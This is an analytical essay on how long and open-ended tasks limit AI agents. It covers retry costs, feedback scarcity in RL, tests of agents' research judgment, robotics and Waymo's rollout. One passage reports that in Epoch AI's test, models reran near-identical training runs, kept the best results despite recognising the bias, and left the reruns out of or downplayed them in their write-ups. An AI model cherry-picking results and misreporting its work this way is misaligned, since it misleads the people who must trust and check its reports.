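The assumption that attempts are independent conflicts most clearly with the data. If attempts were independent and METR's fitted curves were right, a model's repeated runs on a task would all have the same outcome about 60% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that they did 83% of the time. Models tend to succeed at a given task every time or fail every time, so a second attempt helps less than one would expect from the average success rate.

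An agent that averages a one-in-61 success rate across 61 different 160-hour tasks might have a one-in-61 chance at each task, in which case it would eventually complete them all by retrying. Or it might always succeed at one task and never at the other 60, in which case retrying would waste money. Real tasks probably lie somewhere in between, so 61 underestimates the average number of attempts needed.

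Checking the work in stages reduces how much the agent has to do. Suppose the 160-hour task divides into 20 parts of eight hours, and a test shows whether each part is right before the next begins. Each part then takes 1.23 attempts on average, so the agent does about 197 hours' worth of work in total, compared with about 9,700 if it had to attempt the whole task 61 times. The total grows in proportion to the task's length, for the same reason that a combination lock is easy to open if it clicks at each correct digit. A team of models also split up the work, and voted on each move, to complete the million-step Tower of Hanoi. Many programming jobs divide naturally like this, although an early design mistake may pass every test until the parts have to work together.

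### Curves that fall more gently

The half-life model has a constant risk of failure, but the risk may fall as a task goes on. An agent that has worked well for ten hours has probably understood what the task requires, so it may be less likely to fail in the eleventh hour than it was in the first. Engineers who study how long machine parts last often use the Weibull distribution, which allows for this with one extra number, k:

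success = 2^(−(T/h)^k)

With k = 1, this is the half-life model. With k below 1, the risk of failure falls over time, so long tasks are more likely to succeed than under the half-life model. If k is 0.5, for instance, a task four times as long as the horizon has a 25% chance of success instead of 6%.

METR's curve also falls more gently than the half-life model. Rearranging its formula gives the average number of attempts as 1 + (T/h)^c, where c depends on the slope β, so the number of attempts follows a power law for tasks much longer than the horizon. The table compares the average number of attempts for an agent with a 27-hour horizon, using illustrative values of k and c.

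| Length of task | Half-life model | Weibull, k = 0.5 | METR's curve, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 54 hours | 4 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 160 hours | 61 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| 270 hours | 1,024 | 9 | 11 |
| 540 hours | about 1 million | 22 | 21 |
| 2,700 hours | about 10³⁰ | 1,024 | 101 |

All three columns start from the same time horizon, so a horizon alone can't show whether the cost of retrying is exponential. That depends on how often an agent succeeds at tasks far beyond its horizon, which benchmarks measure badly because such successes are rare and very long tasks are expensive to build. METR (2026) warned in January that its curve has only two parameters and does not fit the top and bottom of the range separately. Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible curve stays close to METR's for tasks longer than 30 minutes. This is mild evidence for the power law, but the longest tasks in the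 data take only about 30 hours.

OpenAI's records of its own staff's work allow a rough test of the half-life model, under which doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finished delegated research tasks without human intervention. The figures below are as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They cover two ranges of task lengths, and the midpoint of the longer range is twice that of the shorter one.

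| Month | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Half-life prediction for 4–8 hours | Success on 4–8 hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 5% | 13% |
| October 2026 | 46% | 21% | 35% |

In both months, success fell more gently with task length than the half-life model predicts. A Weibull curve would need a shape parameter k of about 0.45 to match. The 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI fits the same pattern. Under the half-life model, that horizon would imply a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and 8% success on three-hour tasks, far below the 46% that OpenAI reported for tasks of about that length.

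This result could be misleading for two reasons. Researchers may delegate a long task only when they expect the agent to succeed. OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed between March and October.

The other reason is that the average success rate over easy and hard tasks can fall slowly with length even if every individual task follows the half-life model. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 100 hours on half of its tasks and one hour on the rest. It completes 47% of ten-hour tasks and 44% of twenty-hour tasks, so length seems to matter little. But nearly all of its successes come from the easier tasks, and a harder twenty-hour task would take about a million attempts. Differences between tasks are large in practice. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks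 involving inference (running a trained model).

The gentle curves are encouraging about the share of long tasks agents can already do, but they are much weaker evidence that persistence will complete any particular task. They also make high reliability harder to reach. If an agent has a 27-hour horizon, the longest task it can complete 99% of the time is about 23 minutes under the half-life model, 16 minutes under METR's curve with c = 1, and 20 seconds under the Weibull curve with k = 0.5. An agent may therefore complete some month-long jobs and still be too unreliable to do a short one unsupervised.

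### Ord's estimate of the hourly cost

The budget for a task depends on the price of each attempt as well as the number of attempts. In his December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord pointed out that METR's trend could mislead if developers were achieving longer horizons by using ever more computation. Since GPT-2, parameter counts had grown about 4,000-fold and tokens generated per task about 100,000-fold. If cost rises faster than the horizon, he wrote, the trend, like Formula 1, shows what is possible but not what is practical.

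Ord defined a model's hourly cost as the cost of running it on a task at its 50% horizon, divided by the length of that horizon in human hours. He used a METR chart showing how the time horizons of several models rose with the amount spent per task. He couldn't use METR's total spending because METR runs each model until more computation stops helping, and sometimes spends many times more than necessary to be sure of that.

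Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so every line with a slope of 1 represents a constant hourly cost. For each model, Ord found the cheapest such line that touched the model's curve and called the point of contact the sweet spot. Doubling the spending more than doubles the horizon before that point and less than doubles it afterwards. He also marked a saturation point, where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

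A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour on this chart. At their sweet spots, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. They cost far more near their limits. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour at the start of its plateau. At its full horizon of 1.5 hours, where it fails half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the human rate.

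Even for a single model, cost can rise steeply with task length. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per task. Tasks 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much, so the cost per task rose roughly with the cube of the length.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expected practical use of agents to fall further and further behind METR's trend. He acknowledged that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an older and expensive model. In a second chart, which counted tokens instead of dollars, models with longer horizons also tended to use more tokens, but the gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others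 was smaller.

### The reply from METR's task data

A 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong uses METR's records of individual runs to reach the opposite conclusion. It divides the cost of each successful run by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. For tasks near each model's 50% horizon, the median ratio for current frontier models was about 3%, with no upward trend from one model to the next. On this account, AI bills have risen because models are completing longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them.

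The reply also explains why Ord's figures are so much higher. The horizontal axis of his chart shows the most a model may spend on any one task, and most tasks cost much less than that. A model's 50% horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks longer than the horizon, which need a large allowance. In effect, Ord's method divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but on Ord's chart it needs an allowance of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. The reply estimates that his method overstates the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

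This criticism is convincing because a spending limit is not an average cost. It also undermines the upward trend, since an error that varies from a factor of 9 to a factor of 64 could easily create or hide one. Ord's figures still show how large a budget a company must allow if it wants everything a model can do.

The reply also has a selection problem, which its writer admits. It counts only successful runs, and models probably succeed at the tasks that happen to be cheap. Among successes, the cost relative to a person falls as tasks get longer, which the writer attributes largely to this effect. Including failed runs raises the median for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failures were expensive, and barely changes it for most of the others. The dollar figures are also approximate, because METR recorded only total tokens for most runs and the price depends on the split between input and output.

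Another part of the reply avoids most of the selection problem. The writer set a spending limit for each task and counted any success that exceeded it as a failure. The 50% horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no limit and with limits from 1/4 down to 1/32 of the human cost. The tighter limits shortened the horizons only modestly, though they left fewer models to fit.

A company can enforce such a limit by stopping every run that reaches it, which also caps the cost of failures. With a limit of 1/32 of the human price and a success rate of 50%, computation costs at most 1/16 (about 6%) of the human price per success. Even if retrying a failed task never works, the company can try each task once and give the failures to a person. The total is then at most about 53% of the cost of using people for everything, before the cost of checking. For benchmark software tasks near the horizon,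 the evidence therefore favours the reply, and rising computing costs do not explain away METR's trend.

### What agents cost in use

More recent spending figures are high, but they measure spending per day rather than how cost grows with task length. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents in October 2026 at $2,400 a day at list prices, and Udinmwen puts the highest bills at $23,000 a day. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, an engineer costs $960 for an eight-hour day, so the median researcher's agents cost two and a half times as much.

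Those agents also averaged 5.7 eight-hour days of running time per researcher each day, eleven times as much as before. The bill could therefore rise steeply even if the cost of each completed task were falling. OpenAI probably pays less than list price for the computation. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, which suggests that staff value the agents highly. But these numbers aren't enough to calculate a cost per useful result.

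The price of an attempt and the number of attempts determine how long a task can be before a person is cheaper. Suppose every attempt costs 3% of the human price, whether or not it succeeds, and checking is free. Retrying is then cheaper than a person if it takes fewer than 33 attempts on average. Under the half-life model, tasks reach that limit at about five times the agent's horizon, or 137 hours for an agent with a 27-hour horizon. The 160-hour task takes 61 attempts, so it costs 1.8 times the human price. Under either of the gentler curves in the table, it costs about a fifth of the human price or less.

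If each attempt cost ten times more, or 30% of the human price, the limit under the half-life model would drop from 137 hours to 47. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would make up this roughly threefold drop in less than six months. Even a tenfold disagreement about hourly cost therefore matters less than whether the horizon keeps growing.

Checking can easily cost more than the computation. If a person has to review every attempt and each review takes 5% of the time needed to do the job, reviewing raises the cost of an attempt from 3% to 8% of the cost of having a person do the job. The 160-hour task then costs nearly five times as much as having a person do it, and most of the money goes to the reviewer.

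## Judging open-ended tasks that lack a quick test of success

Reviewing can take more effort than any other part of a task, even when everyone agrees what the finished work should do. With an open-ended task, the reviewer may not know what a good result looks like, and may not find out for months.

The lack of a quick test of success is a separate difficulty from a task's length. Multiplying two enormous numbers by hand takes a very long time, but the goal is clear and a computer can check the answer at once. Someone told to run a shop well must first decide whether to aim for profit this year, loyal customers or a second branch. Changing supplier may take a year to show its effect, and by then a new competitor may have affected sales too. A developer who wants to train an AI to run shops must also invent the practice tasks and decide how to score them.

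All of this could delay AGI, but the length of the delay depends on the cause. If the obstacle is the number of possibilities, more computation and better search will help, at the rate the budget formula gives. If the obstacle is a lack of feedback, a thousand times more computation may achieve very little, because nobody can tell which of the extra attempts was best. A reliable judge that is easy to run could remove much of that delay at once. If it takes two years to find out whether a plan worked, no amount of computation can shorten that wait.

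A task with an unclear goal can still give good feedback. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. The program detects when the player has finished a level, whereas no such program checks how well someone runs a shop. ARC-AGI-3 therefore needs no human judge, and developers can let a system practise on similar games as often as they like.

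### How much a pass or a fail can teach

Suppose an agent works on a task for hours and then learns only whether it passed. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only if both answers were equally likely. If the agent passes with probability p, the average information per attempt is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

An agent that nearly always fails learns almost nothing from failing again.

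| Chance of passing | Information per attempt | Attempts needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 bits | about 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 bits | about 88 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00002 bits | about 47,000 |

Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, provides much more feedback than a pass-or-fail task. The model predicts each token of a text and then receives the correct one. If each token provides three bits of information, a text of 10,000 tokens provides 30,000 bits, while an attempt of the same length at a pass-or-fail task provides at most one.

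Toby Ord makes this comparison in a series of essays, which *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum summarises. He estimates that RL reduces the information a model could learn per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. At three bits per token, that range implies attempts of about 330 to 330,000 tokens. He also finds that RL training scales much worse than either pretraining or letting a finished model compute for longer on each question. In the discussion he wrote that a lot of recent progress had come from RL and that he didn't think this was sustainable. He expected developers to return to pretraining for some of their gains and eventually combine all three methods.

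The same arithmetic helps separate the two possible obstacles. Picking out one possibility from N takes log₂ N bits, which is about 40 bits for the trillion codes of a twelve-step combination lock. If every attempt gave a full bit, 40 attempts would be enough, and a thirteenth step would add only three or four more. But when one code opens the lock and the rest simply fail, the first attempt gives about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ bits. At that rate, 40 bits take about a trillion attempts. A huge space therefore requires a huge number of attempts only when the feedback is poor, although choosing the next attempt can still take a lot of computation.

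### Objections to Ord's argument

Much of what a model learns from text is trivial, such as which of two synonyms a writer chose, whereas a single bit about whether a proof is correct may be exactly what the developer wants the model to learn. So a ratio of 30,000 to one in information may be a much smaller ratio in useful information.

An attempt can also give more feedback than a pass or a fail. A program that crashes produces an error message, and a test suite shows which tests failed. Developers are working on ways to use this feedback, such as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The limit of one bit per episode therefore applies only to pass-or-fail rewards, and developers can often choose another kind.

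A reader in the discussion raised an economic objection, drawing on a post by OpenAI. Costs may be rising exponentially, but if the value of the results rises exponentially too, companies can keep paying. That would keep supply growing for longer without making RL more efficient.

So far, software has not shown the slowdown that Ord's argument suggests. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, noted that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable fraction of compute spending. METR's November figure, a doubling every 3.6 months, is still tenfold a year. The prediction also covers 2027, however, and it concerns tasks with automatic checks, for which developers can produce enormous amounts of feedback.

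### Feedback that is noisy or late

Open-ended work often has no quick test of success, so someone has to judge it. If a judge is right 75% of the time about work that is equally likely to be good or bad, each verdict provides about 0.19 bits of information about its quality, compared with about 0.03 bits if the judge is right 60% of the time.

Peer review shows how noisy opinions of research can be. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) notes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, and that one committee's verdict carried only about 0.07 bits of information per paper about the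 other's. A verdict may carry more information about the paper's quality, but it takes months to arrive.

Noisy feedback is easier to overcome than delayed feedback. A developer can reduce noise by averaging many opinions. If ten independent judges are each right 75% of the time, their majority is right far more often. Delay limits how much a system can learn each year. If a research direction takes six months to succeed or fail, a system that follows one direction at a time gets two results a year, which provide at most two bits of information. Following 500 directions at once gives 1,000 results a year, but each batch of 500 results arrives together, too late for any result to guide the other 499 directions.

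### Where the training tasks come from

Pretraining uses text that people had already written. RL also needs an environment, which consists of something for the agent to act in and a rule for scoring what it does. Some researchers think a lack of suitable environments is the real bottleneck.

AI developers have repeatedly trained systems on games that seemed to need general intelligence, such as chess, Go and StarCraft, and each time got a system that could play the game and do little else. Training favours whatever scores well on the training tasks, and a narrow skill usually scores well on a narrow task. If few environments reward general skill, more computation will produce better specialised systems, and AGI will not arrive until someone builds the right environments. Human evolution shows that at least one suitable environment exists. But it is poor evidence that such environments are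 common, because any species intelligent enough to ask the question must have evolved in one, however rare they are.

One reply is that AI systems failed for years in environments that developers already had. Developers could simulate the rules of Go, for example, long before AI mastered the game. Language models also learned a wide range of skills by predicting ordinary text, which nobody had written to encourage general intelligence. This makes the strong form of the argument less plausible. A weaker form is still plausible, in which a model becomes good at the kinds of work that developers have turned into scored environments and improves more slowly elsewhere.

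People can't build environments by hand for every kind of work, so several researchers have proposed generating them automatically. Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019), short for AI-generating algorithms, proposes using algorithms to search for better network architectures, better learning methods, and environments to train in. Jiang and colleagues similarly argue that a system should treat choosing what to learn from next as part of the learning problem.

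POET, which Clune helped to build, is an early example. A simulated two-legged walker first learns to cross flat ground. The program then randomly changes the terrain, adding gaps, stumps and slopes, and keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also tests walkers trained on one course on the others, and a walker that does better on another course than the one already there replaces it. Some of the resulting courses were so hard that a walker trained on them from scratch made no progress. Choosing courses of intermediate difficulty also makes sense in terms of information, since an attempt gives the most information when success and failure are about equally likely.

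DeepMind took the idea further in 2021 with XLand, a simulated three-dimensional environment. Its agents trained on about 3.4 million tasks and could then play games they had not seen in training, including hide and seek and capture the flag. The number of possible games was vastly larger, yet practice on this small sample gave the agents some general skill.

Both systems had a program that scored every attempt. So do the newer systems that Kirgis and colleagues list, which can invent candidates but need people to supply the test. AlphaEvolve has language models propose changes to algorithms and keeps those that score well. The Darwin Gödel Machine builds a growing collection of coding agents that rewrite their own code, and selects them by their scores on two programming benchmarks.

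Genewein and colleagues think that training on data that AI systems generate by acting in simulations and in the real world may overcome a shortage of high-quality data fairly smoothly. That seems likely for programming and mathematics. A simulation of running a shop, however, would have to predict how customers respond to a decision, and an agent trained in it would also learn the simulation's mistakes. Generating data automatically helps much more with the number of possible tasks than with the lack of a trustworthy score.

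### METR's tests of judgment

METR has begun to test judgment directly. Its November report, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that matter for AI research but have no automatic check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

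Models are getting better at designing evaluations, though. Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, while models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". An evaluation can presumably meet a minimum standard and still be useless to the people who would have to run it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. With a handful of designs and a few judges, it may be impossible to tell whether models have improved twofold or tenfold.

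METR's other tests of individual models show a similar contrast. METR (2026) reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had solved some software tasks that no public model it had previously tested could solve. On a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR (2026) called the model's successor, Mythos 5.2, a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR based that judgment mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, along with information from Anthropic. It still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

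Choosing the wrong measure of success is a failure of judgment about goals. More search would make it worse, because an agent that optimises the wrong measure more thoroughly ends up further from what people wanted.

### Epoch's test of inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could make a discovery that people had recently made. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time, enough to run eight chips for about two weeks, and had no internet access. They had to invent a way of training a language model that would beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared their methods with SDPO, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it.

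Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement over the existing method, apparently by copying older techniques. A more generous assessment gives 35%, but Sol's method made training considerably slower. In the longer report of the same name, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5's share at 2%, effectively no improvement.

This task had a clear goal and a numerical score, so a lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation. But the feedback took a lot of compute to obtain and was noisy, and the models handled the noise badly. When they stopped making progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. If ten such runs differ only by chance, the best one will typically beat their average by about one and a half standard deviations, so a useless method can look successful. Transcripts show that both models recognised this problem but kept the best results anyway. Sol's write-up left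 out the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

The number of possible methods doesn't explain the result either. Epoch also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and so didn't need to search for the idea. Astra scored highest with a partial reimplementation of SDPO, but still didn't match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several discouraging experiments. Evidently, much of the difficulty was in implementing the idea and knowing when to persist with it.

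The test was small, covering one method and a few models. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. But the misleading write-ups add to the work of using agents, because a person has to check every claim.

### Grading agents on unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents less help in deciding what to aim for. They took the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One asked how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far developers can control them. The other asked how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and a separate allowance of graphics chips to produce a publishable paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the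 two submissions then graded the agent's papers on NeurIPS's six-point scale.

The reviewers gave the agents' papers scores of 2 and 1, both clear rejections. One called the experiments "bizarre", and the other objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few that didn't work. The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, even though most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

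The agents started with ideas similar to the human researchers' first ideas, but dropped them too soon, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. The number of possible ideas was therefore not the reason they failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. They finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so a bigger budget would not have helped.

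A second AI agent and three outside AI reviewing tools did review the drafts. In about fifteen rounds, the second agent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same problems as the human experts. But it mixed the fatal flaws in with minor ones, and the agents that wrote the drafts responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study.

Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it. If so, developers could use AI reviewers to train better AI researchers, and the lack of feedback might not last long. Kirgis and colleagues add that both papers were bad, so the reviewer may reject everything. A reviewer that always rejects gives no information about a paper's quality, even when it is right. Developers could test for this by giving the reviewer a mixture of good and bad papers whose quality experts had already agreed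 on.

The study is also limited because it covers only two questions, and its graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Opus 4.8 is no longer among the strongest models, but a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software produced nearly all of the same failures, so they were not specific to one model.

Tests of newer models on ordinary office work gave a similar result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Because every model failed this yes-or-no standard, the result doesn't show how close they came or how fast they are approaching it.

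### Where progress has accelerated

If automatic feedback matters this much, progress should be fastest where it is available. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration in three of four measures of progress up to April: Epoch's general index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The data best fit a separate trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models started higher than others and improved two to three times as fast. All three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their RL training.

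The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models unusual machine-learning problems, allows only five attempts at submitting working code, and provides no outside tools. A computer scores WeirdML too, so automatic checking may not be enough unless developers also train on similar tasks. This favours the weaker argument about environments. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

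Naam also argues that automatic benchmarks give too favourable a picture, because they can include only tasks that a machine can judge and so leave out much of the messiness of real work. He thinks this selection helps explain why agents manage much shorter tasks inside AI companies than on METR's chart.

The best evidence against poor judgment being a severe obstacle comes from inside Anthropic, where METR assessed in October how much AI was speeding up research. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. If poor judgment in AI systems were severely holding back AI research,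 the pace of progress should not have doubled.

However, the doubling refers to Epoch's general index, which leans towards programming and mathematics, so it is much weaker evidence of progress on open-ended work. Outsiders also can't examine the reasoning closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

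People can also supply the judgment while AI does the rest. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. This arrangement can speed research up a good deal, but the time people spend on these decisions limits the gain. If the decisions take up a fifth of the time on a project, automating everything else can make the project at most five times faster. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would require AI to take over many of the decisions too.

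### Judging work that is better than the judge's

Researchers can score a model's judgment by comparing it with people's. For example, one of the five tasks on which METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 uses a dataset of conceptual arguments that people have rated, and a model does well if its ratings agree with theirs. This works while the model is a worse judge than the raters, but a model that noticed a flaw they had all missed would lose marks for it.

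The lack of a quick test is a tolerable problem for AGI, because the standard is a skilled human, and skilled humans can recognise work at their own level. Their judgment is slow and imperfect, but companies already rely on it to hire, promote and publish. ASI's work is harder to judge, since people may be unable to tell directly whether its business strategy or theory of history is better than the best human one.

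Some methods for judging tasks without a quick test are already in use. A judge can compare two answers without being able to write either. A system can make predictions that events later confirm or refute, which gives reliable but slow feedback. It can also divide its work into steps that a weaker judge can check, as the proof assistant Lean checks a mathematical proof line by line. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this last method. A business strategy has no equivalent of Lean, and its steps may all look reasonable even though the whole plan is bad.

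## Judging tasks in the physical world

Physical work, unlike a business strategy, can often be judged quickly, since anyone can see whether a robot has dropped a cup. But a body adds many quantities that vary independently. A robot hand with 20 joints, each with ten possible positions, has 10²⁰ possible postures, and a sequence of ten postures has 10²⁰⁰ possible versions.

Joint angles are continuous, which usually helps a learner because neighbouring angles call for similar actions. Contact breaks this pattern, because a difference of a millimetre can determine whether a finger touches a cup, and a slightly weaker grip can let the cup slip. Other people's choices add further possibilities, and depend partly on what the machine does.

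As in Go, these counts do not measure how much computation a task needs. Human fingers mostly curl together in a grasp, so real hand postures have a much lower intrinsic dimension than 20. But a machine still has to find this structure, and people tend to underestimate how hard that is. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has refined sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years and abstract reasoning only recently, so the older skills feel easy to us even though they require a great deal of computation.

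### Predicting video

A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can do this for every possible next frame of a video. If a small colour frame consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, the number of possible frames has more than 362,000 digits. Some sceptics conclude that predicting video pixel by pixel involves more possibilities than any computer could handle, so AI can't learn how the physical world works by watching it.

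The count alone doesn't show this. Language models write one token at a time instead of listing every possible answer, and a model can also produce a frame in pieces.

A better version of the argument is that most pixels record unimportant details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of leaves. A child about to step off a distant kerb may fill only 100 of the frame's 50,176 pixels, so training that counts every pixel equally gives the child almost no weight. If a car might turn left or right, a model trained to minimise its average error in each pixel will predict a faint car in both places.

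The usual reply is that a model can predict a compressed representation of each frame instead of its pixels. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), one network turns each frame into a list of numbers, and another predicts the next list from the current one and the action taken. Training compares the predicted list with the next frame's actual list, so the first network can leave out details such as leaves. Designers have to stop it from leaving out everything and producing the same list for every frame, which would be very easy to predict.

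This avoids much of the explosion, but suitable data is scarce. JEPA needs records of what a machine saw, what it did and what it saw next. *From Tokens to States* (2026) puts the supply at about 10⁹ such samples, compared with 10¹³ tokens of text, and concludes that the bottleneck shifts from computation to collecting data. V-JEPA 2, which learns from ordinary video, treats each change between frames as an action. This only partly solves the problem, because a video of a door opening may not show whether a person or the wind pushed it.

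### The delay in self-driving cars

A driver controls little more than a steering wheel, an accelerator and a brake, but has to deal with an enormous variety of situations. Companies have worked on self-driving cars long enough for us to check early forecasts. In 2007, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the Urban Challenge, a race through mock city traffic, and several driverless cars finished it. In 2016 Ford planned to have fully autonomous cars in a ride-hailing service by 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020, but neither forecast came true.

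Sixteen years after the race, the essay *The AI Progress Paradox* noted that driverless cars had covered millions of miles and still weren't ready for general use. It argues that the full size of some problems becomes clear only gradually. A car that can't stay in its lane won't get far enough to encounter windblown rubbish, and until it can handle rubbish, it won't cover enough miles to encounter many fire crews. The writer knew of nobody who had predicted that people would confuse the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

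Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, provides more than half a million rides a week, according to Nusca (2026) in *What California regulators want from Waymo*. It operates in 15 US cities, up from six metropolitan areas in February, as Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*.

But the cars carry passengers only within set areas. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg figures for September in which twelve of these areas total a little over 3,800 square kilometres. That is about 0.05% of the land in the contiguous United States, though a much larger share of its people live there. In October, Waymo announced nearly 650 more square kilometres in five cities within a week, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

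### Whether rare combinations caused the delay

Suppose driving has 30 possible complications, such as black ice or a police officer directing traffic, and each occurs independently on 1% of miles. These complications can combine in about a billion ways. Any particular three occur together on one mile in a million. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. Its cars would therefore have met each set of three about 33 times that quarter.

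Any particular set of five would coincide only once in ten billion miles, too rarely to practise. But there are 142,506 such sets, so one of them would occur about every 90,000 miles, or some 370 times in the quarter, and nearly every one would be new. A car that needed separate practice for each set would never be ready. Waymo's expansion from six areas to 15 in about eight months suggests that much of what its cars learn carries over to new situations, although it also had $16 billion of new investment to pay for the expansion.

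Waymo's recent failures on freeways did not require a rare combination of conditions. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from freeways after three entered a construction closure and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes the department's complaint of "recurring incursions" into construction zones. Similar incidents in May had already led to a suspension and corrective measures, so the company had known about the problem for months. Roadworks are common, but they may be hard because every closure looks different and changes the normal rules of the road.

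Safety standards can also delay a service that already works well. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal crash roughly once every 80 million miles. If a fleet has no fatal crashes in N miles, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/N, so showing that it matches the human rate takes about 240 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles by June. The company calculates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injuries or deaths.

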